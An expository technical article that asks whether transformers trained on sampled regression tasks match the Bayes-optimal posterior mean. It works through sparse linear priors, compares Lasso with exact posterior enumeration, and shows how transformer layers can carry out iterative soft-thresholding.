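# Do trained transformers make Bayes-optimal in-context predictions? Sparse, Fourier and Gaussian-process task priors

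## The experiment and its yardstick

A transformer is a type of neural network that reads a sequence and predicts what comes next. Most large language models are transformers. A trained transformer can learn a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, given a few French words with their English translations and then another French word, it will often produce the right English word. It is hard to judge how good such predictions are with ordinary text. Nobody can write down the distribution the training text came from, so nobody knows what the best possible prediction would have been.

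Small regression problems remove that obstacle. A researcher can choose a probability distribution over functions, train a transformer on examples from functions sampled from it, and compare the model's predictions with those given by Bayes' theorem for the same distribution. The comparison gives evidence about what procedure the network has learned. The network may in effect weigh every function that could have produced the examples by its probability, or it may use a method that needs less computation, such as a standard regression method, whose predictions happen to be close.

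### Training on sampled functions

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, set up the protocol that later experiments largely follow. To build a training prompt, they sample a function f from a chosen distribution, the task prior, then sample inputs x₁, x₂, … independently and write out the pairs (x₁, f(x₁)), (x₂, f(x₂)) and so on. The model has to predict f at each input from the pairs that precede it. The loss is the squared error averaged over all prefixes, so one prompt trains the model for every number of examples k before the query, from zero to the full list.

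In Garg and colleagues' basic experiment, the functions are linear, f(x) = wᵀx, with 20 weights, and both the weights and the inputs come from a standard normal distribution. The network is a small GPT-2-style model with 12 layers, 8 attention heads, a width of 256 and 9.5 million parameters. They trained it from scratch, without any text, for 500,000 steps with 64 prompts per step. They started with easy prompts (5 active coordinates and 11 pairs) and added one coordinate and two pairs every 2,000 steps until they reached 20 coordinates and 41 pairs. This curriculum speeds up training considerably, but in 20 dimensions a model trained without it was just as accurate.

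Every training prompt uses a new function, so the model is trained on about 32 million functions in all. Garg and colleagues checked whether it could simply be memorizing them. They divide the squared error by 20, so that a model that always answers zero scores 1. On that scale, predicting with the best of the 32 million training vectors would leave an error of about 0.2, while the trained model's error after 40 examples is below 0.001. The network must therefore contain some general procedure that turns examples into predictions. Least squares is also such a procedure, which is why Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, remark that it can be viewed as an in-context learner too. This makes it fair to compare a transformer directly with a textbook estimator.

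This protocol has an unlimited supply of functions. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) examines a different question, which is whether a model trained on a small fixed list of functions follows that list or the wider distribution the list came from.

### The best possible prediction

Write P for a prompt, meaning k pairs together with a query x, and M(P) for the model's prediction. Let μ(P) be the posterior mean: the average of f(x) over all functions, weighted by their probability given the context. Now fix the prompt and split the model's error in two:

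M(P) − f(x) = [M(P) − μ(P)] + [μ(P) − f(x)]

Square both sides and average over the functions that remain possible given P. The first bracket is a constant, because the model has nothing but P to go on. The second bracket averages to zero, because μ(P) is the average of f(x). The cross term therefore vanishes, and what remains is

E[(M(P) − f(x))² | P] = (M(P) − μ(P))² + Var(f(x) | P)

Only the first term on the right depends on the model, and it is smallest when M(P) = μ(P). So the posterior mean is Bayes-optimal under squared error, meaning it has the lowest possible average loss under the task prior. *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) applies the same argument to each prompt length separately.

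Averaging over prompts gives the identity on which the whole comparison rests:

error of M = mean of (M(P) − μ(P))² + mean of Var(f(x) | P)

The last term is the Bayes error, the error of the posterior mean. A model's excess error over Bayes therefore equals its mean squared distance from the posterior mean. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, call this excess the Bayes gap and the Bayes error the posterior variance, and point out that the identity holds for models of any architecture. Noise in the outputs adds the same constant to every predictor's error, so it does not change the excess.

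A model that reaches the Bayes error is therefore the Bayes predictor, except perhaps on prompts that have probability zero. If a model's error is 0.001 above the Bayes error, then by Markov's inequality its squared distance from the posterior mean exceeds 0.01 on at most one prompt in ten. (This calculation and the others below without a source were made for this reference.)

Two suboptimal rules, by contrast, can have the same error and make different predictions. Suppose that a transformer and some standard estimator each have an excess error of δ. Each then lies at a root-mean-square distance of √δ from the posterior mean, but the mean squared difference between them can range from 0, if they coincide, to 4δ, if they lie on opposite sides of the posterior mean. So when a transformer's error curve matches that of an estimator known to be suboptimal, the curves alone cannot establish that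 the network runs that estimator.

When the posterior mean can be computed, it is better to measure the transformer's distance from it directly. Subtracting the posterior mean's measured error from the transformer's estimates the same quantity, but the cross term averages out only over many prompts, so this estimate is noisier and can be negative. Wakayama and Suzuki measured the gap directly on a GPT-2 model trained on a mixture of linear and non-linear functions, and it generally shrank as they increased the number or length of the training prompts. *Universal priors* (2026) uses the same measure on a different estimation problem and finds that the trained transformer's squared distance from the exact Bayes estimator was small compared with that estimator's own regret, which is its loss relative to a stronger benchmark.

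Some models output a whole distribution q(y | P) for the next output, and their training loss is −log q(y | P), the log loss. Let p(y | P) be the posterior predictive distribution, the full distribution of the next y given the context and the query. For a fixed prompt the average log loss is

E[−log q(y | P) | P] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

where H(p) is the entropy of p, which the model cannot affect, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when q = p. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, proved this for transformers trained on data sampled from a prior, which they named prior-data fitted networks (PFNs). The exact posterior predictive distribution is thus the optimum, provided the network can express it; with an output divided into bins it can do so only to the fineness of the bins. The excess log loss plays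 the part that squared distance plays above. It is also a stricter test, since a model has to get the uncertainty right as well as the mean.

These facts about the loss functions leave open whether a particular network reaches the optimum. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) states the current view, in nearly these words, that the Bayes rule minimises the pretraining loss and a well-trained transformer performs approximate Bayesian inference. The qualifiers "well-trained" and "approximate" matter because a network of finite size, trained for finitely many steps, may learn a different predictor. Wakayama and Suzuki prove an upper bound on the gap from the optimum for a simplified transformer whose attention gives every example equal weight, but they report only measurements for the GPT-2 model.

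The averages also cover only prompts from the training distribution, so the guarantee doesn't extend beyond it. A model can agree almost perfectly with an estimator on typical prompts and differ from it elsewhere. When Garg and colleagues tripled the scale of the inputs, their model's error after 40 examples rose from 0.0006 to 0.58, while least squares would still have made no error.

### The Gaussian linear case

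The natural reference point is the case with which Garg and colleagues began: linear functions, standard normal weights, no noise. Suppose k is smaller than the number of weights d. The examples then fix the part of w that lies in the span of the inputs and carry no information about the rest. Under the prior, the rest is still normal with mean zero. The posterior mean therefore keeps the known part and sets the unknown part to zero, which gives the weight vector of smallest Euclidean length that fits the examples, the minimum-norm least-squares solution. The same vector is the MAP estimate, the single most probable parameter value given the context, because a standard normal density is highest where the length is smallest. With noise of variance σ² in the outputs, the posterior is again normal, its mean and its peak again coincide, and both equal

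(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the context inputs and y holds their outputs. This is ridge regression, least squares with a penalty on the squared length of w, at a penalty strength of σ².

In the noiseless case, the unknown part of w has d − k dimensions, each contributing a variance of 1. The normalised Bayes error is therefore 1 − k/d, which falls linearly to zero at k = 20. From there on, all of the model's error is Bayes gap. Garg and colleagues report errors of 0.02 at 20 examples and 0.0006 at 40, so the model comes very close to the posterior mean without matching it exactly.

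Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, found the same in 8 dimensions. Their 16-layer model agreed closely with least squares. It agreed much less with one step of gradient descent, or with ridge regression using a penalty that was unnecessary because the data had no noise. Smaller models matched other predictors, and models came closer to the Bayesian estimator as their width and depth grew. Researchers still use this case because everything in it has a closed form. For instance, *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) compares a transformer's output distribution with the exact one, using three weights and six noisy examples.

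A network that averages over the posterior, one that searches for the most probable weights and one that runs least squares would all give the same answers here, so even perfect agreement with the yardstick can't show which method a network uses. The yardstick also depends on the training distribution, even when the test prompts come from a different one. Garg and colleagues trained a model without noise and tested it on noisy outputs. Except near k = 20, its errors tracked those of least squares, although ridge regression would have been optimal for those prompts. This result doesn't count against Bayesian prediction, because least squares is optimal under the noiseless training prior when there are fewer than 20 examples. With more than 20, the noisy examples contradict that prior, so it no longer defines an optimal prediction.

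### Priors that separate the candidates

The posterior mean can differ from both the most probable value and the minimum-norm solution, as a small invented example shows. Suppose that the context determines every weight but one, that the last weight is 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, and that the query is 1 on that coordinate and 0 on the others. The most probable value and the minimum-norm solution are both 0, but the posterior mean is 0.4, a value the weight can never take. Answering 0 gives an average squared error of 0.4, and answering 0.4 gives 0.24. The difference is 0.4 squared, or 0.16, as the identity requires.

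A normal distribution has its mean and its peak in the same place, and conditioning on linear observations leaves it normal. Priors with many zero weights, or with weights confined to a few values, lack one or both of these properties. Their posteriors can be lopsided or have several peaks, so the posterior mean may not resemble any of the weight vectors that explain the data well. A curved f does not by itself cause these problems. If f is a weighted sum of fixed sine and cosine waves with normal weights, it is still linear in the weights, so minimum-norm least squares on the waves is again the posterior mean, as Panwar and colleagues note.

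Bayesian averaging and penalised optimisation are less distinct than they look. Lasso belongs to the second family. It is least squares with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, and it gives the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior. In *On bayesian estimation and proximity operators*, Gribonval and Nikolova (2018) recall an earlier result on denoising, the problem of estimating a quantity from a direct observation with added Gaussian noise. For any prior, the posterior mean in this problem also solves some penalised least-squares problem, but the penalty is generally not the one that a MAP estimate under the same prior would use. *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective* (2013) concludes that reading a penalty as a statement about the prior can mislead.

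For sparse priors the two penalties differ. *Bayesian l₀-regularized Least Squares* (2017) derives the penalty whose solution is the posterior mean under a spike-and-slab prior, which puts some probability on exactly zero and spreads the rest over other values. That penalty is typically non-convex, while the Lasso penalty is convex. The useful question about a trained transformer is therefore whether its predictions match the posterior mean under its own task prior. Showing that some optimisation could produce them would not settle this, because the exact posterior mean can also be produced that way, at least in denoising.

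### The checks

The most common check plots error against k for the transformer and the rival estimators on one graph. The identity holds separately at every k, so the plot shows where in the context a model falls short, which an average over k could hide. Without the Bayes error on the graph, though, the plot only ranks the predictors and doesn't show how far they are from the optimum.

A further comparison uses the model's implied weights, the weight vector it is in effect using. Akyürek and colleagues estimate these by holding the context fixed, querying the model at many new inputs and fitting a linear function to its answers. They then compare the fitted coefficients with the weights of a textbook estimator. This comparison is natural for linear functions under any prior, because the posterior mean of wᵀx is the dot product of x with the posterior mean of w. A Bayes-optimal model must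 therefore be linear in the query, with the posterior mean of w as its implied weights.

When both predictors are linear in the query and the inputs are standard normal, the squared distance between their weights equals their mean squared difference in prediction. Comparing implied weights therefore gives the same overall distance as comparing predictions, but it also shows which coordinates are wrong, for example whether a model has found the zeros in a sparse vector. If the model is not linear in the query, the linear fit discards the nonlinear part of its predictions, so the predictions themselves have to be compared.

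Some checks examine the shape of the predicted function. Garg and colleagues moved the query along a random line with the context fixed, and the predictions followed the correct straight line as long as the query was of ordinary size. They also computed the gradient of the prediction with respect to the query, and it pointed almost exactly along the part of the weight vector w that the examples determine. For functions of a single number, Panwar and colleagues evaluated the model across the whole interval and took a Fourier transform of its predictions to find which frequencies the predicted function contained. They also shuffled the examples in linear prompts, since a posterior does not depend on their order, and the model's error hardly changed. Least squares does not depend on the order either, so passing this test does not show that a model is Bayesian, though failing it would show that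 it is not.

### Two kinds of proxy

A proxy is an estimator that stands in for the exact posterior and takes less computation. It can enter these experiments in two places. One is inside the model, where the network may have learned gradient descent, or something like Lasso, because that is as close to the posterior as its size allows. Panwar and colleagues hypothesize that this is why small transformers behave like gradient descent on linear problems.

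The Bayesian benchmark in an experiment may also be a proxy. For many non-Gaussian priors, the posterior mean takes too much computation, so researchers plot a substitute. For some small problems, Panwar and colleagues approximate the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws random samples from it. For larger ones they use estimators with a strong record, such as Lasso, and leave open whether these are close to the posterior mean. In one set of experiments, they replace the Bayesian predictor with a second transformer, trained on the full distribution of tasks. This is a sensible way to test whether two training regimes produce the same predictions, but it can't show that transformers are Bayesian, because it assumes that the second transformer is.

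The two kinds are easy to confuse. If a transformer's errors match those of Lasso, the network may be running something like Lasso. It may instead be computing the posterior mean, with Lasso so close to it that their errors look the same on the graph, or both may miss the posterior mean by similar amounts in different directions. Plotting the error of the exact posterior mean on the same graph would narrow this down considerably. Even without that curve, no predictor can beat the posterior mean on average, so if a transformer's error falls below the yardstick's by more than sampling noise, the yardstick was a proxy.

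## Sparse weights: three non-zero coefficients out of twenty

A weight vector is sparse when most of its entries are zero. Garg and colleagues tested this case in 2022 by changing only the task prior in their linear experiment. They drew 20 weights from a standard normal distribution as before, then kept three at random and set the other 17 to zero. The outputs had no noise. The positions of the three remaining weights are called the support, and a predictor that finds them has only three numbers left to estimate.

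Minimum-norm least squares, the optimal rule for dense weights with fewer than 20 examples, can't exploit sparsity. The sparse weights are still uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variances, so its normalised error after k examples is still 1 − k/20, or 0.75 after five examples and 0.5 after ten. A model with clearly lower error must be using the fact that most of the weights are zero.

### The transformer and Lasso have similar errors

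Garg and colleagues used the same network and length of training as for dense weights. The curriculum also limited the support, because they drew the three non-zero positions from the coordinates active at that stage of training. Five active coordinates allow only 10 possible supports. The number grew to 1,140 by step 30,000, and the remaining 470,000 steps used the full problem.

The trained model reached a normalised error of 0.58 after five examples and 0.09 after ten. Lasso, a standard method for sparse problems and the baseline in this experiment, reached 0.62 and 0.08. The transformer did about as well as Lasso, so it had learned to use sparsity. Garg and colleagues stress that Lasso has no closed-form solution and requires iterative minimisation, while the transformer produces its answer in a single forward pass.

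The transformer's small lead at five examples is weak evidence that it beats Lasso. Garg and colleagues tried five values for Lasso's penalty strength, from 1 down to 0.0001, and kept 0.01 because it gave the lowest error at ten examples. Another value might have done better at five. The lead may also reflect sampling noise. If the sparse results average over 1,280 prompts, as the dense ones do, each error near 0.6 has a standard error of roughly 0.03.

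Panwar and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with the same dimension and number of non-zero weights, choosing the Lasso penalty on a separate batch of prompts. The error curves for the transformer and Lasso were also close together. The model's implied weights were close to those of least squares when it had few examples, and came to agree with Lasso's as it received more. In a plot of the recovered weights for one function, the non-zero positions stood out once the model had more than ten examples.

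They attribute the early agreement with least squares to small weights. The prior is symmetric about zero, so after one or two examples the posterior mean should still be near zero, and the least-squares weights are also small. When both vectors are close to zero, their agreement is weak evidence about which method the transformer uses.

The later agreement with Lasso is harder to interpret. Panwar and colleagues regard it as consistent with Bayesian prediction if Lasso is close to the posterior mean. They left open whether it is, and write that computing the posterior mean "appears to be intractable" for this prior. They used sampling on some small problems with sign vectors and low-rank matrices, but not with sparse weights.

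### Lasso belongs to a different prior

The usual argument for treating Lasso as Bayesian is that it gives the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior. To see why, suppose that the outputs have noise of variance σ², and that each weight independently has the Laplace density (λ/2)exp(−λ|w|). By Bayes' theorem, the negative logarithm of the posterior density is then, up to a constant,

‖y − Xw‖² / (2σ²) + λ Σ|wᵢ|

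This is the quantity that Lasso minimises, so its solution is the peak of the posterior.

In Garg and colleagues' task, 17 of the 20 weights are always exactly zero. Their prior is therefore not a Laplace prior, under which a weight is never exactly zero. Lasso produces zeros because the Laplace density has a sharp corner at zero, which can keep the peak of the posterior there. That posterior still gives no probability to a weight of exactly zero.

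Lasso also reports the peak of the posterior, whereas the posterior mean minimizes expected squared error. Helgøy and Li (2019), in *A Noise-Robust Fast Sparse Bayesian Learning Model*, note that a fully Bayesian analysis would use the posterior mean or median. They add that the Bayesian Lasso, which samples the whole posterior under a Laplace prior, sets almost none of the weights exactly to zero and so doesn't select variables. Using the mean instead of the peak under a Laplace prior therefore loses the exact zeros that made Lasso attractive for sparse problems.

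Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart (2015), in *Bayesian Linear Regression with Sparse Priors*, go further and call Lasso "essentially non-Bayesian". Their proof concerns a simple case with n unknown values, s of them non-zero, and one noisy observation of each. With a penalty λ of about √(2 log n), Lasso's estimate is at a distance of order √(s log n) from the truth, which is close to the best any method can guarantee. The full posterior under the matching Laplace prior does much worse, putting essentially no probability within a distance of order √(n / log n) of the truth as n grows. For n = 10,000 and s = 10, ignoring constants, the two distances are about 10 and 33.

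A rough calculation explains the larger distance. A Laplace prior with this λ has a variance of 2/λ², or 1/log n. A vector drawn from the posterior has a squared error of about that size on each coefficient that is truly zero, which adds up to about n / log n over n coefficients. The peak of the posterior is exactly zero for most of these coefficients, so it avoids the accumulated error. Castillo and colleagues say the underlying conflict is that λ must be large enough to push most coefficients to zero but moderate enough to allow for the others. They conclude that Lasso works because of the geometry of the posterior's peak and not because of its link to Bayes' theorem.

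Castillo and colleagues' result is about the Laplace posterior, and no transformer in these experiments was trained on Laplace weights. The result does show that Lasso's good record in sparse problems is not evidence that Lasso approximates Bayesian averaging. Castillo and colleagues also study priors that first pick the number of non-zero weights, then their positions, then their values. Garg and colleagues' prior has this form, with the number fixed at three. Under suitable conditions, the posterior for such priors approaches the truth at rates broadly comparable to Lasso's. Lasso's error may therefore still be a reasonable stand-in for the true posterior's error in large, noisy problems, but the case of 20 weights and no noise has to be worked out separately.

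### The exact posterior

For 20 weights with three non-zero, the exact posterior is not hard to compute, because there are only 1,140 ways to choose three positions out of 20. For each support S, let X_S be the three columns of X that belong to it. If S is the true support, then the outputs are y = X_S w_S plus noise, where the three weights w_S are standard normal. The outputs are therefore jointly normal with mean zero and covariance X_S X_Sᵀ + σ²I. All supports are equally likely beforehand, so Bayes' theorem gives

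p(S | X, y) ∝ N(y; 0, X_S X_Sᵀ + σ²I)

where the right-hand side is the density of that normal distribution at the observed outputs. This is the marginal likelihood of the support, meaning the probability it gives to the data after averaging over its possible weights.

Once the support S is fixed, the problem is a three-dimensional Gaussian one, so the mean weight vector ŵ_S is the ridge solution with X_S in place of X, and zeros in the other 17 entries. The posterior mean of the whole vector is the average of the 1,140 vectors ŵ_S, each weighted by p(S | X, y). Computing this for 1,280 test prompts at 40 context lengths takes about 58 million small matrix calculations, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes.

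As the noise goes to zero, every support fits exactly three examples perfectly, because it gives three equations in three unknowns. Each support S has a single solution w_S = X_S⁻¹y, with posterior weight proportional to exp(−‖w_S‖²/2) / |det X_S|. The posterior is spread over 1,140 weight vectors and favours supports that fit the outputs with weights of ordinary size.

With a fourth example, only the true support fits the data. The three weights on a wrong support would have to satisfy four equations, and because the inputs are continuous random variables, the probability that this happens for any wrong support is zero. The equations then determine the true support's three weights. In general, s + 1 noiseless examples are enough to recover a vector with s non-zero weights, whatever its dimension. The Bayes error is at most 0.85 with three examples, because it can't exceed the error of minimum-norm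 least squares, and it is zero with four.

| Predictor | Normalised error, k = 5 | Normalised error, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum-norm least squares (calculated) | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Lasso (Garg and colleagues) | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Transformer (Garg and colleagues) | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Exact posterior mean (calculated) | 0 | 0 |

This answers the question that Panwar and colleagues left open, at least for this task. From four examples on, the posterior mean is the true weight vector, so Lasso's ordinary error is also its mean squared distance from the posterior mean. On a scale where predicting zero gives an error of 1, that distance is 0.62 after five examples, so Lasso is still far from the posterior mean. After ten examples it is fairly close. The transformer's errors after five and ten examples, 0.58 and 0.09, are likewise entirely Bayes gap.

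The agreement between the implied weights and Lasso's also becomes less informative at larger k, because any competent method would find the true weights with enough examples. Lasso, the transformer and the posterior mean all do, apart from a little shrinkage from the Lasso penalty. The comparison is informative from four examples up to the point where Lasso reliably succeeds. Panwar and colleagues quote a bound of 2s log(d/s) + 5s/4 from the literature on convex recovery methods for the number of examples needed for exact recovery. With s = 3 and d = 20, this is about 15, compared with four for the exact posterior.

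Without noise, however, this range tests a model's ability to search more than its ability to average. From four examples on, the posterior has only one candidate left, so a program that tried every support and kept the one that fits would match the Bayesian predictor without computing probabilities. Averaging matters only with one to three examples or when the outputs are noisy.

Enumeration also quickly becomes impractical. With 1,000 weights, ten of them non-zero, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ supports. Kumar, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) study the closely related prior in which each weight is independently zero or normal in *Spike-and-Slab Posterior Sampling in High Dimensions*. The posterior is again a weighted mixture of normal distributions, one per support, and they call sampling from it notoriously challenging. Earlier methods with guarantees needed either very high or very low noise,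 or at least as many measurements as weights, up to a constant factor.

Kumar and colleagues give the first algorithms that provably sample this posterior in polynomial time at any noise level with fewer measurements than weights. The algorithms still need at least on the order of s³ measurements, times a power of the logarithm of the dimension. For s = 3 the cube alone is 27, so the guarantee doesn't cover five or ten examples in 20 dimensions, but it isn't needed for a problem that small. It is fair to call sparse regression intractable in general, but not the problem on which Garg, Panwar and their colleagues tested transformers.

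### A worked example

A problem with three weights, only one of them non-zero, shows how the candidate predictors differ. The non-zero weight is equally likely to be in any of the three positions, its value is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and there is no noise. The first example has input x = (2, 1, 0.5) and output y = 1.

Three weight vectors can explain it: (0.5, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2). The marginal likelihood of each position is the density at 1 of a normal distribution with variance xᵢ², which is proportional to exp(−wᵢ²/2) / |xᵢ|, where wᵢ = 1/xᵢ. The exponential favours small weights. Dividing by |xᵢ| favours large ones, because a small input lets a wider range of weights produce an output close to 1. The results are 0.441, 0.607 and 0.271, which normalise to probabilities of 0.33, 0.46 and 0.21.

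The posterior mean is the average of the three vectors, weighted by these probabilities, which is about (0.17, 0.46, 0.41). It fits the example exactly, but all three of its entries are non-zero, although the prior allows only one non-zero weight. In the next table, the expected error is the mean squared error on a new standard normal input, averaged over the three possible vectors.

| Rule | Weights after one example | Expected error |
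|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | (0.17, 0.46, 0.41) | 0.96 |
| Minimum-norm least squares | (0.38, 0.19, 0.10) | 1.17 |
| Always zero | (0, 0, 0) | 1.36 |
| Most probable vector | (0, 1, 0) | 1.44 |
| Smallest sum of absolute weights | (0.5, 0, 0) | 1.45 |

The last row is the Lasso solution as the penalty goes to zero. It differs from the most probable vector under the true prior, so Lasso is not even the MAP estimate for this task. It also has a larger error than answering zero, because it puts all its weight on a single position whose probability is only 0.33. Minimum-norm least squares spreads its weight over all three positions and does better. A Bayesian predictor would therefore look more like least squares than like Lasso at this stage, and Panwar and colleagues found the same pattern in the transformer's implied weights at small k.

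The second example is x = (2.2, 1, −0.5), again with y = 1. A weight of 0.5 in the first position would give 1.1, and a weight of 2 in the third would give −1. Only (0, 1, 0) still fits, so the posterior puts all its probability there after s + 1 = 2 examples. The vector with the smallest sum of absolute weights is (0.476, 0, 0.095), which also fits both examples exactly. Its sum is 0.57, compared with 1 for the true vector, so minimising the sum does not recover the true vector. The minimum-norm solution is (0.39, 0.19, 0.08).

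The inputs in this example are chosen to make Lasso fail. The first coordinate has much larger inputs than the others, so even a small weight on it has a large effect on the output. Lasso users usually rescale their variables to prevent this. In Garg and colleagues' task, all coordinates have the same distribution, but with only five examples their sizes still differ substantially by chance, and the columns of X are also correlated by chance. Such differences and correlations are much less common with 20 examples.

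The posterior's certainty in this example is also sensitive to noise in the outputs. A weight of 0.475 in the first position gives outputs of 0.95 and 1.05, both within about 0.05 of the observed values. If the outputs had noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the first position would have a posterior probability of 0.36, and the posterior mean would be about (0.17, 0.64, 0). With a standard deviation of 0.01, the first position would again be practically ruled out.

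### Why the transformer falls short

This fragility suggests one explanation for the gap. A trained network's arithmetic is only approximate, and small errors in it would act much like noise in the outputs. The network's predictions might therefore follow the posterior for slightly noisy data, even though its training data had no noise.

The size of this effect depends on how closely a wrong support can fit by accident. Suppose the three true weights have size 1, and define misfit as the square root of the summed squared errors over all k examples. On average, one of the 1,139 wrong supports then has a misfit below about 0.002 after four examples, 0.06 after five, and 1.1 after ten. The outputs have a standard deviation of 1.7. So to reach zero error at four examples, a predictor must distinguish explanations that differ by about one part in a thousand, while at ten examples the true support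 is easy to distinguish.

The dense experiment gives a rough idea of the precision to expect. After 40 examples, Garg and colleagues' model has an error of 0.0006, which is what exact least squares would have if the outputs contained noise of about 2.4 per cent of their standard deviation. In the sparse task, the same relative precision corresponds to a noise level of 0.04. After four examples, about 23 wrong supports typically fit to within that distance, though some need implausibly large weights. After five examples, the average is about 0.4 wrong supports. Limited precision could therefore explain most of the gap at four examples, but probably only part of it at five. At ten examples, it would produce an error of about 0.0003, while the observed error is 0.09. The precision figure comes from a different trained model, so this estimate could easily be off by a factor of a few, but explaining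 an error of 0.09 would require a noise level more than ten times higher.

There must therefore be another explanation at ten examples, and the amount of computation the search requires is a plausible one. The exact calculation compares 1,140 supports and solves for three weights jointly in each. The network's internal vector has only 256 coordinates, too few to reserve one for each support, and its 12 layers limit how long it can compute. These limits don't prove that the network can't do the task, since a clever procedure could discard most supports early. The algorithm of Kumar and colleagues takes a similar approach. It first runs a standard sparse-recovery method, keeps the weights that are clearly non-zero, and then samples only among the supports that contain them. A network that had learned only the initial recovery step would behave like Lasso and fail in the same cases.

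The errors fit this account reasonably well. Both the transformer and Lasso have large errors at five examples and small ones at ten, even though the posterior is already exact at four. But similar errors don't establish a similar method, because other methods that find the weights gradually, such as picking one coordinate at a time, might produce a similar curve. The next section covers how a transformer can be built to run Lasso, which shows only that this explanation is possible.

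Too little weight on these errors in the training loss seems a less likely cause. The loss averages over all context lengths, and beyond about 15 examples there should be little error left to remove. Most of the loss above the Bayes error must come from contexts of four to about a dozen examples, so better predictions there would reduce the training loss. Training could still fail to find them, for instance if a partly correct search over supports did not improve predictions until it was nearly complete.

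A few experiments could distinguish between these explanations, and all of them would take little compute at this size. The simplest is to add noise of known variance to the training outputs, say with a standard deviation of 0.5, and compare the model with the enumerated posterior mean for that variance. With noise, the optimal predictor changes smoothly with the data, so errors of a few per cent in the network's arithmetic would hardly matter. If the gap disappeared, limited precision would be the better explanation for the noiseless results; otherwise, the search would be.

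For the noiseless model, one can compute the posterior mean under a range of assumed noise levels and find the level that best matches the model's predictions. If the model is computing the posterior mean with limited precision, roughly the same level should fit at every k. A best-fitting level of 0.05 at five examples and 0.7 at ten would rule out that explanation.

An experiment could also vary the number of supports. In 20 dimensions there are 20 with one non-zero weight, 190 with two and 1,140 with three. Training a separate model for each number of non-zero weights, with enough noise that accidental near-fits are equally troublesome for each, would show whether the gap grows with the number of supports to search. If the number of sequential steps is the limit, deeper networks should narrow the gap.

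Testing on prompts where Lasso and the posterior mean disagree strongly, as they do in the worked example, would help show which of the two a model resembles. These prompts still come from the training distribution, so a Bayesian predictor should still predict well on them. They have little effect on averages over all prompts once k is large, which is one reason the published curves can't distinguish the two methods. It would also help to compare prompts with one to three examples separately. With so few examples, the posterior mean averages over many supports, and a model that only searches for a sparse solution would have a visibly higher error than one that averages.

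## How a transformer can carry out Lasso

Programs solve Lasso by making repeated small corrections, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers. If each layer can make one correction, a 12-layer network can make twelve in a single forward pass, which might explain why its errors come so close to Lasso's on sparse problems. Several groups have worked out weights that make a transformer do this.

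### One correction per layer

The simplest algorithm for Lasso is iterative soft-thresholding, or ISTA. It looks for the w that minimises

½‖y − Xw‖² + λ Σ|wᵢ|

and each iteration has two steps. A gradient step reduces the squared error:

z = w − Xᵀ(Xw − y) / h

Here h is the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, a choice that keeps the step from overshooting. Soft-thresholding then sets entries of z within θ = λ/h of zero to exactly zero and moves every other entry towards zero by θ.

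Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 0) and the context contains two examples with inputs (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Both outputs are 1. Here h = 3, and a penalty of λ = 0.3 gives θ = 0.1. If w starts at 0, both predictions are too low by 1, so the gradient step adds a third of each input to w and gives z = (0.667, 0.333, 0.333). Soft-thresholding turns this into (0.567, 0.233, 0.233).

The vector z already fits both examples and is the minimum-norm least-squares solution, so without shrinking the algorithm would stop there. Shrinking makes both predictions 0.2 too low. The next gradient step adds 0.133 to the first weight, whose input is 1 in both examples, and 0.067 to each of the others. Shrinking then subtracts 0.1 from each weight. The first weight therefore gains 0.033 per iteration, while the other two each lose 0.033 until they reach zero.

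| Iterations | First weight | Second and third weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.567 | 0.233 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.133 |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.849 | 0 |
| Lasso solution | 0.850 | 0 |

The result has the right support, but the penalty keeps the first weight at 0.85 instead of 1. A penalty ten times smaller would cut this error from 0.15 to 0.015, but the two weights that should be zero would then take 98 iterations to reach it.

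Attention can supply the gradient step because the gradient is a sum over examples:

Xᵀ(Xw − y) = Σᵢ (wᵀxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

In an attention layer, each position computes a score for every other position as a dot product of two vectors, then sums vectors from those positions, weighted by the scores. Suppose every position stores the current estimate w next to its own input and output. The dot product of (w, −1) with (xᵢ, yᵢ) is wᵀxᵢ − yᵢ, the amount by which the current estimate overshoots example i. If the layer uses this as the score and sums the inputs xᵢ weighted by it, the result is the gradient.

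The softmax in standard attention makes every score positive, but these errors can have either sign. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the softmax with a ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. One attention head then handles the examples where the prediction is too high, and another handles those where it is too low. The query's unknown output is set to zero, and an extra entry marks the context examples so that the query is not counted as one of them.

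The feed-forward part of the layer works on each position separately and also consists of ReLUs. Two of them produce the threshold:

S(z) = ReLU(z − θ) − ReLU(−z − θ)

For z = 0.667 and θ = 0.1 this gives 0.567, and for z = 0.05 both terms are zero. One layer therefore carries out one full iteration. After the last iteration, an attention layer multiplies w by the query to produce the prediction.

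### How many layers it takes

Bai and colleagues prove that a transformer of this kind can bring the Lasso loss, averaged over the examples, to within ε of its minimum. It needs at most two heads per layer, a feed-forward width of at most 2d, and about βB²/ε layers. Here β is an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX/k, and B is twice the maximum length allowed for the Lasso solution. The network's weights fix the step size in advance, so the theorem needs a bound on the eigenvalue.

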